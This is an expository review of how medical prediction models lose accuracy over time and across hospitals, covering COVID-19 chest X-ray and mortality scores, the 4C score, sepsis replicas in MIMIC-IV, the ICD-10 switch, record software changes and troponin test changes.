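*Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (Masoomi, Al-Kandari and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained on the public collections did transfer. The researchers excluded children and known duplicates and processed all the images in the same way. Accuracy was 96.8% on 847 public images and 93.7% on 320 X-rays from Kuwait. But the Kuwaiti test was easier than hospital practice, because the researchers selected the 320 X-rays from about 1,000 and left out uncertain diagnoses and mixed infections. Doctors had also diagnosed some of the viral pneumonias partly from the same X-rays.

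The study's accuracy and Brier scores for the public images also cannot both be right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, and the scores for the three classes add up to 0.0019. An accuracy of 96.8% means about 27 errors, and in each of them the model must have given the correct class a probability of 50% or less. Those errors alone would bring the total to at least 0.008.

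### Use on patients

According to the Allen School, at least one network built on public data, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", because hospitals usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

Hospitals did use commercial tools. The Royal Bolton Hospital in England ran software from the Indian company Qure.ai on every chest X-ray, according to the BBC's *The groundbreaking way to search lungs for signs of Covid-19*. One of the hospital's radiologists told the BBC that it helped doctors decide whom to admit and whom to send home. The software's training data included more than 2.5 million chest X-rays, about 500 of them from confirmed COVID-19 patients, so it was a different kind of product from the networks that DeGrave and colleagues audited.

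In *Re-purposing qXR for COVID-19*, Qure.ai reports that more than 28 sites used qXR and that it had an AUC of 0.90 on the company's own test set of 11,479 X-rays, 515 of them from patients with COVID-19. At the usual threshold, sensitivity was 91% and specificity 78%, which works out to a positive predictive value of 16%. In a BBC report on Bolton, Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist at the University of Adelaide, said that nobody had yet presented evidence from randomised trials that such tools made a difference to doctors treating COVID-19 patients.

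## Predicting death and deterioration in COVID-19 patients

Image classifiers were meant to detect COVID-19. Once laboratory tests could do that, hospitals needed to know which infected patients were likely to die or need a ventilator. Researchers published hundreds of models for this purpose, mostly regression equations and points scores based on age, vital signs and blood tests.

*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) reviewed these models and was updated as new ones appeared. The final version, from 2022, covers 381 new prognostic models and 225 external validations of existing ones. Of these 606 entries, the reviewers judged 545 (90%) to be at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. Among the low-risk entries, AUCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 in development studies and from 0.56 to 0.78 in external validations.

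Those ranges come from different models and different kinds of people, so the difference between them does not measure how much worse a model performs at a new hospital. Four of the seven low-risk new models are the Qcovid models, which predict hospital admission and death in the general British population. Ranking people by risk is easier in that population than among hospital patients, because it includes both healthy young adults and frail old people. All 22 low-risk external validations come from one study of 411 patients at a London hospital. Those validations included only one of the seven new models, a slightly different version of the one by Carr and colleagues.

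### How the reviewers judged risk of bias

The reviewers used PROBAST, a checklist that covers how a study chose its participants, measured its predictors, defined its outcome and analysed its data. A high risk of bias in any of these areas makes the whole entry high risk. The rating is a judgement about methods, so it suggests that the reported performance is overstated but does not show by how much.

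Analysis was the weakest area, with 530 of the 606 entries at high risk. In 151 entries, it was the only area not at low risk. The median new model was based on 414 patients, of whom 74 had the outcome. With so few events, a model easily fits chance patterns, and its predictions for new patients become too extreme. Researchers had not properly corrected for this overfitting in 250 entries and had handled missing data badly in 290, often by dropping every patient with a missing value. Dropping these patients can distort a model because doctors order more tests for sicker patients.

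The choice of patients can also inflate performance. Some studies left out patients who had neither recovered nor died by the end of the study, although their outcomes may be the hardest to predict. Hu and colleagues, who built a mortality model in China, excluded patients who stayed in hospital for less than seven days, but a doctor using the model at admission cannot know how long a patient will stay.

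### Twenty-two models at one London hospital

The 22 low-risk validations come from Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*. They rebuilt published models from their original descriptions and applied them to 411 adults admitted to University College Hospital between February and April 2020. Of these, 115 died and 180 deteriorated, meaning they died or needed more breathing support than standard oxygen. Seventeen of the models were designed for COVID-19, and the other five were older scores such as NEWS2, which British hospitals use to detect patients who are getting worse.

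The highest AUC was 0.78, which NEWS2 achieved when predicting deterioration within a day and the Carr model achieved when predicting deterioration within 14 days. Age alone predicted death with an AUC of 0.76, and oxygen saturation alone predicted deterioration with the same AUC.

Gupta and colleagues also compared the models' net benefit, which adds one point for each patient correctly selected for treatment and subtracts a penalty for each patient selected needlessly, averaged over all patients. The penalty is the odds at the risk threshold. At a threshold of 20% it is 0.25, so four needless treatments cancel out one correct one. No model had a consistently higher net benefit than age or oxygen saturation alone. Poor calibration cannot explain this, because the researchers first recalibrated every model to the London patients. But with only 411 patients, they could have missed a small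 advantage.

Without recalibration, the predicted probabilities were poor. Six of the nine models that gave probabilities had calibration slopes below 0.6. The worst was a model by Huang and colleagues, for which the actual odds of deterioration were about a seventieth of the predicted odds. A different outcome definition probably explains much of that error. The model was built to predict "severe" disease, which included an oxygen saturation of 93% or less at rest, while the London test counted only breathing support and death. At least half of the London patients had a saturation of 91% or less on arrival, so they already met the original definition.

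### Eight models in 18 countries

Data from a single hospital cannot show how much a model's performance varies between places. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* (de Jong, Rousset and colleagues, 2022) used individual records from 46,914 hospital patients to test eight models that predict death. The patients came from 27 cohorts in 18 countries and were admitted between November 2019 and April 2021. The models' pooled AUCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.80.

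| Model | AUC in development | AUC in its original validation | Pooled AUC | Likely AUC in a new cohort | Observed deaths ÷ predicted deaths | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score (UK) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72–0.86 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| Wang clinical model (China) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63–0.87 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Xie model (China) | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
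| Hu model (China) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.41–0.92 | 0.61 | 0.32 |

The fifth column gives 95% prediction intervals, which estimate where the AUC would fall in another cohort. A confidence interval for the pooled AUC is narrower because it reflects uncertainty only about the average. The Hu model's prediction interval extends below 0.5, so the model might rank patients no better than chance in some places.

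The accuracy of the predicted number of deaths varied even more. On average, 29% fewer patients died than the 4C score predicted, but the prediction interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths runs from 0.21 to 2.39, so a new hospital could have about a fifth of the predicted deaths or more than twice as many. The Xie model's average ratio was 0.96, close to the ideal of 1, but its interval is wider, from 0.21 to 4.28. Its calibration slope of 0.45 also shows that its predictions were too extreme. They were too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients, and these errors partly cancel out in the total.

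Fewer than 4% of patients died in the cohort from a Brazilian hospital, compared with 47% in the cohort from a hospital in China. A model with a fixed intercept can predict the right death rate at both hospitals only if its predictors account for the whole difference.

The ranking of the models is less certain than it appears in the table, because no cohort had data on all the predictors. De Jong and colleagues could test the 4C score in only six cohorts, compared with 24 for the Wang clinical model. After adjusting for country, they still found that the 4C score ranked patients best. They also had to estimate the Wang model's intercept from a published chart, which may account for some of that model's calibration error.

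### A flawed estimate or a changed population

A model can score lower at a new hospital for two reasons. The original estimate of its performance may have been too high, so that the model would have scored lower even on new patients from the same wards in the same month. Better study methods would prevent this. Alternatively, the estimate may have been right for those patients, but treatment, vaccination, the virus or admission policy has since changed, or differs at the new hospital. In that case, hospitals need to test and update the model wherever they use it.

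The most direct way to tell apart the possible explanations for a model's failure is to test it on new patients from the original hospital and period. Few such tests exist for these models. Vaccines, later variants and the routine use of steroids cannot explain the low AUCs in London, because Gupta and colleagues' patients arrived before all three. Differences between hospitals could still explain them, since ten of the 17 COVID-19 models came from China.

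Testing old and new scores on the same patients gives stronger evidence, and Knight, Ho and colleagues (2020) did this in *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*, using British patients from May and June 2020. COVID-GRAM, a score developed on COVID-19 patients, had an AUC of 0.71, down from 0.88 in its original study. The Xie model's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.73. CURB65 and A-DROP, which were designed for ordinary pneumonia, reached 0.72 and 0.74. If the new population were the main problem, scores built for a different disease should have done worse than those built for COVID-19. Knight and colleagues suggest that the newer scores were overfitted to small groups of patients in Wuhan.

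The evidence against the Xie model is less clear. Its developers had corrected for overfitting, which lowered the AUC only from 0.89 to 0.88. The correction may have missed some of the overfitting, or the remaining loss may come from the choice of patients and from real differences between hospitals. The AUC of 0.98 was already a reason for caution, because a model seldom does much better on new patients than on its own training data unless the new group is small or unusually easy to rank. The British test also has a weakness, since only 1,753 of 22,361 patients had all the measurements the model needs, largely because British hospitals do not routinely measure lactate dehydrogenase on admission.

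A slope well below 1 is typical of overfitting but does not prove it, because a predictor can also have a weaker effect in another population. The evidence for real change is clearest when a model built on thousands of patients still predicts poorly. *Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability* (Van Klaveren, Zanos and colleagues, 2022) studied two such models. COPE was developed on data from 5,831 Dutch patients and NOCOS on data from 12,163 patients in the New York area, all from March to August 2020. The study tested both on patients from September to December 2020.

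| Model | Tested in | AUC | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPE | Netherlands | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.98 |
| COPE | New York | 0.78 | −0.33 | 0.82 |
| NOCOS | New York | 0.77 | −0.50 | 1.33 |
| NOCOS | Netherlands | 0.81 | −0.39 | 1.55 |

NOCOS overestimated deaths at the hospitals that had supplied its training data. Mortality there had fallen from 21.0% to 10.1%, and a sample of 12,163 patients is too large for chance to explain the difference. NOCOS's predictions were also not extreme enough, as its calibration slopes above 1 show. This is the opposite of overfitting, and Van Klaveren and colleagues think the model's developers had shrunk the predictors' weights too much.

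The drop in mortality had begun within the training period. A model trained only on Dutch data from March 2020 predicted 17.1% mortality in the second wave, but 10.0% of patients died. Training on the whole first wave lowered the prediction to 12.3%, and accounting for the date of admission brought it to within half a percentage point of the actual rate. In New York, the same adjustment still left an overestimate of 5.2 percentage points, so the trend in the first wave could not fully predict mortality in the second.

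A model's AUC can be low because patients have similar predicted risks, even if the model has not become less accurate. When van Klaveren and colleagues used NOCOS to predict which second-wave patients in New York would need a ventilator, the AUC was only 0.69. They calculated that it would have been 0.67 if every predicted probability had been correct, so the low AUC reflected how similar the patients' predicted risks were. If the observed AUC had been well below 0.67, a change in the relationship between predictors and outcome would have been the more likely explanation.

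The type of repair that works can also suggest why a model failed. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, followed a version of NOCOS into spring 2022. Its AUC hardly changed, from 0.772 on the original validation patients to 0.758 on 25,677 later ones, but the average gap between predicted and observed risks grew from 4.7 to 11.9 percentage points. Repeatedly updating only the intercept reduced the gap to 2.1 points. One would expect this pattern if the overall risk of death had fallen while the predictors kept their relative importance. An overfitted model would usually need its slope corrected as well.

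### The 4C Mortality Score from 2020 to 2022

The 4C score avoided the most common flaws. *A Systematic Review of Predictor Composition, Outcomes, Risk of Bias, and Validation* (2024) identified 242 COVID-19 scores and recommended only this one for clinical use.

Knight and colleagues built the score on 35,463 patients from 260 British hospitals, of whom 11,426 died. They started with 41 possible predictors, discarded those with too many missing values and filled in the remaining gaps by multiple imputation, which uses a patient's other data to estimate what is missing. They then used penalised regression to get weights for eight predictors, and rounded the weights to points. A 74-year-old man, for example, gets six points for his age and one for his sex. Diabetes, a respiratory rate of 24 and a urea level of 8 mmol/L add one point each, while an oxygen saturation of 90% and a C-reactive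 protein level of 120 mg/L add two each. If he has all of these and is fully alert, his total is 14 out of 21.

The researchers tested the score on 22,361 patients admitted after the training period. The AUC was 0.77, close to the 0.79 in development. Gradient-boosted trees with more variables reached only 0.78.

They also reported perfect calibration, with predicted and observed mortality both at 30.1%, but this is probably too favourable. If patients in each of the score's four risk groups had died at the same rate as in the development data, mortality would have been 32.6%. A later paper by the same team used the death rates of these 22,361 patients to convert scores into probabilities. If the researchers had already done this in 2020, the average prediction would have matched observed mortality automatically. Still, the risk of death at a given score had fallen only slightly, and the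 score continued to rank patients by risk.

*Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19* (Knight, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) tested the score on a larger group, 76,588 patients admitted during the second wave, between August 2020 and February 2021. The AUC was 0.78 and the slope 1.09. Mortality at each level of the score had barely changed. The table shows these mortality figures alongside results from an Italian university hospital in 2022.

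| 4C score | Died, UK, May–June 2020 | Died, UK, August 2020–February 2021 | Died, Italy, January–July 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 4–8 | 9.9% | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| 9–14 | 31.4% | 32.8% | 13.9% |
| 15 or more | 61.5% | 63.9% | 41.7% |

Knight and colleagues report second-wave mortality of 17.4%, but this counts only patients who died without first receiving breathing support or critical care. Including the other deaths raises it to 25%, which is still lower than the 30% of early summer 2020. Mortality within the risk groups was almost the same in both periods, so the second wave must have included more patients with low scores.

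The stability is surprising, because the share of patients given steroids had risen from 12% to 54%. Knight and colleagues point out that the variant then spreading in Britain may have been deadlier. If the two changes cancelled each other out, the score stayed accurate partly by luck. The score was also less accurate in some places and months than overall. In December 2020, for example, the odds of death were about 30% higher than predicted. The researchers still concluded that the score did not yet need recalibration.

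By 2022, the 4C score overestimated the risk of death. *Is the 4C Score Still a Valid Item to Predict In-Hospital Mortality* (De Vito, Colpani and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,186 patients in Italy when the Omicron variant was dominant. The AUC was still 0.78, but in each of the three higher risk groups the odds of death were only 35% to 45% of those in Britain in 2020. Multiplying every patient's predicted odds by about 0.4 would correct most of the error. Most of the Italian patients had been vaccinated and some had received early antiviral drugs, but the comparison is also between different countries, so it cannot separate the effects of these changes.

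Maze, Williman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of risk prediction scores for adults hospitalized with COVID-19*, found a similar error in New Zealand. Among 2,319 patients admitted in early 2022, the 4C score predicted that 15.5% would die, but only 6.3% did. The AUC was 0.87, higher than in Britain. The New Zealand patients were younger and more varied in age, which makes ranking easier, so the higher AUC does not show that the score had improved.

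Recalibrating the intercept and slope improved the predictions, but adding vaccination status to the model did not. Vaccination may still have lowered the death rate. About 79% of the patients had received at least two doses, so vaccination status could do little to distinguish between them, and people whom vaccines had kept out of hospital were not in the study. Maze and colleagues suggest that different admission criteria may partly explain why mortality was lower than in other countries. Half of the patients stayed for two days or less.

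These changes affect whom a hospital might safely send home. In New Zealand, 55% of patients scored below 8, and 0.9% of those patients died. In Britain in early summer 2020, mortality was similarly low (1.2%) only among the 7% of patients who scored 3 or less. If British hospitals had used the New Zealand cutoff then, between 4.5% and 7.7% of the patients they classed as low-risk would have died.

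## Intensive-care models after changes in diagnosis codes, record software and laboratory tests

The COVID-19 models lost accuracy partly because the patients, the treatments and the virus changed. A model can also fail when a hospital changes how it records the same kind of care. Much of the evidence comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which shares its intensive-care records with researchers through the MIMIC databases. Because all the patients come from one hospital, researchers can study the effect of time separately from differences between hospitals.

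For years, hardly anyone could train a model on earlier patients in the MIMIC database and test it on later ones. To protect privacy, the database's curators shift each patient's dates by a random amount, to somewhere between 2100 and 2200. Researchers could not tell which patients came first, so they split them into training and test sets at random. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained the real year of each stay under a special agreement. A newer version of the database, MIMIC-IV, places each patient in a three-year period.

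### Replicas of two commercial sepsis models

Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, used MIMIC-IV to study how the performance of sepsis models changes over time. The models sold by Epic and Dascena are not public, so the researchers built replicas from the companies' published lists of inputs. Dascena lists age and six vital signs, while Epic lists more than 40 inputs, including diagnoses of chronic illness.

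The study covered about 50,000 patients from 2008 to 2019. The models used up to 24 hours of data, ending six hours before sepsis began, as defined by Sepsis-3, or before a random time for patients without sepsis. For each list, the researchers trained a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which processes the hourly data in sequence. They first split all the patients at random, then trained new models only on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on other patients from those years and from three later periods. The table gives the AUCs, including those of models trained on Epic's list without the diagnoses.

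| Inputs and model | Random split, all years | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's list, recurrent network | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Same, without diagnoses | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic's list, regression | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Same, without diagnoses | 0.669 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
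| Dascena's list, recurrent network | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena's list, regression | 0.731 | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The recurrent network on Epic's list had an AUC of 0.787 in the random split. When trained on data from 2008 to 2010, it reached 0.729 on other patients from those years but 0.525, little better than chance, on patients from 2017 to 2019. The random split also had more training data, which may explain part of the difference between 0.787 and 0.729.

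Yang and colleagues attribute most of the later fall to a change in diagnosis codes. In October 2015, American hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). A patient with heart failure might have the code 428.0 before the switch and I50.9 after it. A model trained in 2008 to 2010 has a weight for the old code. No new patient has that code after the switch, so the feature is 0 for everyone and the model scores them all as if they did not have heart failure. The new code is in the record but was not in the training data, so the model has no useful weight for it.

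To test this explanation, the researchers removed nine diagnoses, including diabetes, heart failure and chronic kidney disease, and retrained the models. The recurrent network's AUC then fell only from 0.716 to 0.671. Using the diagnoses had raised its AUC by 0.004 in the random split but lowered it by 0.146 in the 2017–2019 data.

The switch could explain why the AUC had already dropped to 0.578 in 2014 to 2016, even though 21 of those 36 months came before it. Suppose the AUC was 0.723 before October 2015, as in the previous period, and 0.525 afterwards, as in the next one. If patients arrived evenly, 34% of the pairs used to calculate the period's AUC compare two patients from before the switch, 17% compare two from after it, and 49% compare one of each. If the network ranked the mixed pairs with an accuracy halfway between the other two, the period's AUC would be 0.64. But the switch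 may also have raised or lowered all later patients' scores together. If that shift was large enough, the network would rank only about half the mixed pairs correctly, and the AUC would be 0.58, which matches the result.

The switch can therefore explain the early drop, but the match does not prove that the switch caused it. A more direct test would be to divide the patients from 2014 to 2016 by the version of their diagnosis codes.

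The diagnoses do not explain why the regression on Epic's list got worse, since its AUC fell by 0.080 with them and 0.082 without them. In a regression, a feature that is 0 for everyone adds nothing to any score, so the other features can still rank the patients. The recurrent network is more vulnerable because it passes the diagnoses through layers that rescale values by their spread in the training data. If the new codes had their own inputs, those inputs were always 0 in training, and a later 1 could be rescaled to a very large number. This would explain both the collapse and the shift in everyone's scores, but Yang and colleagues did not test it.

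All six versions lost between 0.02 and 0.06 from 2014–2016 to 2017–2019, including the two that used only age and vital signs, so something else had also changed. One possible cause is how staff looked for infection, because the timing of laboratory samples affects when a patient counts as septic under Sepsis-3. Staff took fewer samples in the first ten hours of a stay, and the average onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission to intensive care. Screening tests for MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, fell by 86%, while blood cultures fell by only 16%. If routine screening counted towards a suspected infection, less screening would delay the recorded onset of sepsis in equally ill patients and change which cases met the definition, even though its wording stayed the same.

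None of these were Epic's or Dascena's own models, so 0.525 is not the accuracy of a product in use. Yang and colleagues could not find some of Epic's inputs in the database, and they did not retrain the models on later patients, which a hospital might do. The first Epic Sepsis Model was a regression, so the regression replica, which fell from 0.706 to 0.626, resembles it more closely than the recurrent network does.

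*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports a smaller drop in performance for a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted from 2017 to 2019, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than expected from its results for 2008 to 2010.

### Diagnoses that jumped in October 2015

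Translating the old diagnosis codes into new ones is difficult because only 5% of the old codes have a one-to-one match, as Ellis, Hsu and colleagues note in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (2020). The number of codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486. Developers of prediction models often use software that groups the codes into broader categories, which should make the switch less disruptive.

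Ellis and colleagues followed three grouping systems through the switch, using insurance claims for more than 18 million privately insured Americans. In two of the systems, about one category in six rose or fell by at least 20% in October 2015. The third system has only 19 broad categories, and none changed that much. The table shows some of the largest jumps in the system that the US Department of Health and Human Services uses to adjust payments to insurers.

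| Category | Change in recorded prevalence |
|---|---|
| Heart attack | +131.5% |
| Unstable angina and similar conditions | −31.6% |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | +92.4% |
| Diabetes without complications | −19.1% |
| Completed pregnancy with complications | −54.5% |

Recorded heart attacks more than doubled overnight because the department's system had begun to include a type that lacks a characteristic sign on the electrocardiogram. Another of the three systems already included this type and showed no meaningful change. Recorded diabetes with complications jumped for a similar reason. Under the old codes, doctors could record diabetes and low blood sugar separately. The new revision has a single code for both, which the department's system counts as diabetes with complications.

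A model that adds a fixed amount of risk for a heart attack would add it for more than twice as many people after the switch. Many of them would have a type of heart attack that the category did not include in the training data. A check for missing values would not reveal the problem, because the feature still contains data.

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) tested prediction models, which Ellis and colleagues had not done, in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*. Using 239,246 admissions in MIMIC-IV, they trained models to predict death in hospital separately for each year from 2008 to 2019, then tested every model on every year. The models generally did best when the training and test years were on the same side of the switch in diagnosis codes, even though the researchers had merged the old and new codes into common chapters, such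 as diseases of the circulatory system. The share of patients who died was stable, so a change in mortality does not explain this pattern. The researchers had to estimate each admission's year and could be wrong by one year, which may make the change at the switch look sharper than it was. Their main conclusions held when they used the dataset's original three-year periods.

The effect of the switch to ICD-10-CM depends on the condition. *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording* found little change in seven of eight categories. The eighth, psychotic disorders other than schizophrenia and schizoaffective disorder, was recorded less often after the switch. The study links this drop to the software clinicians use to look up diagnoses, because the codes attached to a search term affect which codes they choose.

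Diagnosis codes often supply the outcome a model predicts as well as its inputs. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues trained models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on later years, up to 2021. None of the AUCs changed significantly from year to year. At one hospital, the predicted probabilities of sepsis and delirium became less accurate, but those of kidney injury did not. The researchers suspect that coding practice played a part, because they had identified sepsis and delirium from discharge codes and kidney injury from laboratory criteria. Many of them worked for Dedalus, a health software company. They evaluated the models at the end of each stay, when the record is most complete, so the stable AUCs are weaker evidence about warnings early in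 a stay.

### From item 211 to item 220045

In 2008, seven years before the new diagnosis codes arrived, Beth Israel replaced its intensive-care software, CareVue, with MetaVision. Both systems give each kind of measurement an item number, but the numbers differ. Heart rate was item 211 in CareVue and became item 220045 in MetaVision. White blood cell count had three numbers in CareVue and a different one in MetaVision, according to *Rethinking clinical prediction* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2018).

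In their 2019 study, Nestor and colleagues measured the effect using data from 21,877 stays from 2001 to 2012. Their models used 181 vital signs and laboratory results from the first 24 hours to predict whether a patient would die in intensive care. In the main comparison, they retrained each model every year on all earlier patients and tested it on the next year's patients.

A model built on raw item numbers has separate inputs for item 211, the old number for heart rate, and item 220045, the new one. After the switch, the input for 211 is empty, and the model treats every patient as if nobody had measured their heart rate. The input for 220045 was empty in all the earlier records, so the model could learn nothing from it. This happened simultaneously to every measurement that had a new number.

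The researchers repaired the inputs by using expert knowledge to sort the 181 items by hand into 68 clinical concepts, then converting the values to common units and averaging them. Items 211 and 220045 both became "heart rate", and three kinds of glucose test became one concept. The table compares the original and grouped inputs. The largest drop is the difference in AUC between the first test year, 2003, and the worst later year.

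| Model | Average AUC, raw items | Average AUC, grouped | Largest drop, raw items | Largest drop, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (recurrent network) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Grouping reduced the largest drop for every model, and the simpler models did best. For predicting stays longer than three days, grouping reduced the random forest's largest drop from 0.10 to 0.03.

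Annual retraining did not solve the problem by itself. Just after the switch, the earlier records contained almost nothing under the new numbers, and for some time the old records outnumbered the new. Only GRU-D, which has built-in handling of missing values, began to recover, after about two years of new data. Automatic methods worked less well than grouping the items by hand. Compressing the raw items into 68 statistical combinations gave worse results than using them unchanged. Matching the items' text descriptions to a medical dictionary somewhat helped the regression and GRU-D, but not the other two models.

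A random split hid much of the drop in performance because it put patients from both software systems in the training set. With raw items, the random forest had an AUC of 0.82 in a random split but averaged 0.76 when tested year by year. With grouped items, the AUCs were 0.86 and 0.85.

Grouping only partly replaces retraining. In the 2018 paper, Nestor and colleagues trained a random forest with grouped items on 1,982 patients from 2001 and 2002 and left it unchanged. Its AUC on patients from 2012 was 0.744, well below the average of 0.85 for the forest they later retrained every year. The small training set may explain some of the difference but probably not most of it, because the retrained models performed almost as well in the first test years as they did with ten times as much data. Making the groups also took expert work, and they apply only to this database, so another hospital would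 have to make its own.

### One name for several laboratory tests

Grouping solves the problem of one measurement having two names, but it does not help when a laboratory introduces a new test under the old name, as many have done with troponin. This protein enters the blood when heart muscle is injured. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues explain in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* that older tests were positive almost only after a heart attack, while high-sensitivity tests are also positive in other conditions. A model trained on the older results may treat any detectable troponin as a sign of a heart attack, which would be wrong for many patients given the new test.

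The units can change as well. When the American health system Asante introduced a high-sensitivity test, it told staff that results would be in nanograms per litre instead of nanograms per millilitre. A model that receives only the number would get 40 instead of 0.04 for the same concentration.

A hospital may use several troponin tests at once. According to *A pipeline to further enhance quality, integrity and reusability*, some emergency departments run a rapid test before the laboratory runs a more formal one, and researchers may not know which test produced the result they have. High-sensitivity tests measure either troponin I or troponin T, and the diagnostic thresholds for the two were derived from different populations (*Impact of switching high-sensitivity cardiac troponin assays on risk stratification*, 2026).

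Laboratories can prepare for a change of test by running the old and new methods side by side. *Comparison of ADVIA Centaur ultra-sensitive and high-sensitive assays for troponin I* describes a laboratory that did this for three months before replacing the old method. Before the new values enter patients' records, a hospital could use paired results like these to check how a model's predictions would change.

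There is less evidence that laboratory changes have harmed a model. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicted death within two weeks for patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals. They looked for shifts by comparing a trained model's outputs before and after each change. They detected no shift when two of the hospitals adopted high-sensitivity troponin tests in February 2015.

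They did detect shifts at a third hospital, where testing fell for BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots). The model's AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases and, after the change in BNP testing, by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. These subgroup figures are uncertain because the published error ranges include only the variation from retraining the model with different random starting weights, not chance differences between patients.

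In Toronto, a change in how often doctors ordered a test altered the model's output, while a change in the chemistry of the troponin test had no detectable effect. A new test could still harm the predictions of other models. This model had 91 inputs, and troponin may have had little influence on its predictions, whereas a model for patients with chest pain would depend on it much more.

### When and how often staff take measurements

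A doctor's order for a test can be a sign of concern about the patient, whatever the result. So can an order for antibiotics, which the first Epic Sepsis Model used as a predictor. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study by Agniel and colleagues in which the timing of an order was more useful to a model than the result for up to 86% of laboratory tests. Many models use this information deliberately. Nestor and colleagues, for example, gave their models inputs for whether staff had measured each item in a given hour and how long ago they had last measured it.

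Inputs that record whether a test was ordered depend on local routines. If a hospital adds a test to a standard set that doctors order for everyone, the order no longer indicates a doctor's concern about a particular patient, but the model may still raise each patient's predicted risk.

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained three models on 7,762 patients from Beth Israel's MetaVision years to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The simplest model used mainly the latest value of each measurement. A second added trends and variability, and a third added the timing and frequency of measurements. To test how well this information transfers, Pike applied all three models to 21,682 later patients at Beth Israel and 43,878 patients at 204 other American hospitals.

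| Inputs | AUC, later patients at Beth Israel | AUC, 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Trends added | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Timing and frequency also added | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends improved the predictions in both tests. Adding timing and frequency improved them slightly more at Beth Israel but had no clear benefit at the other hospitals. It reduced the error of the predicted probabilities at only 48% of those hospitals, and it made the predictions slightly worse on average when each hospital counted equally.

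When Pike trained the models on patients from many hospitals, timing and frequency did improve predictions, both at hospitals outside the training set and at Beth Israel. They did so even when Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients, the size of the original one. Adding later Beth Israel patients to the original training set produced no clear benefit at other hospitals. The variety of hospitals therefore seems to matter more than the number of patients, although the two databases also differ in their patients and in how they define some measurements.

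Pike also simulated a hospital that measures less often, by deleting three-quarters of the measurements at random. The model with timing inputs then did worse than the one without them, even when both were trained on the multi-hospital data. Retraining the model with timing inputs on similarly thinned records restored its advantage but made it less accurate on complete records. In practice, the loss could be larger or smaller, because staff would not choose at random which measurements to skip.

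Pike cites two other 2026 studies that cast doubt on these inputs. Yamamoto and colleagues found that they made models predicting death from sepsis transfer less well, and Zou and colleagues found that they added little to kidney injury predictions that already used trends. Leaving these inputs out of the model trained at Beth Israel would have lowered its AUC on the hospital's later patients by only 0.006.

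## Risk models whose probabilities drifted while their ranking held

New diagnosis codes and record software worsened some models' performance almost immediately. Slower changes in medicine can move a model's predicted probabilities further from patients' actual outcomes over a decade, even while its AUC stays the same. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, tracked this process for nine years in US Veterans Affairs hospitals.

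### Seven models of kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that often develops in hospital, for example after major surgery or a drug that is toxic to the kidneys. An early warning might lead a doctor to choose a different drug. Davis and colleagues used admissions from 2003 to build seven models that predict acute kidney injury. Some were regressions, and others used machine-learning methods such as a neural network and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The researchers then tested the unchanged models on admissions from each of the next nine years. All seven models had the same training patients and the same test patients, so differences in how their performance changed over time reflect the methods.

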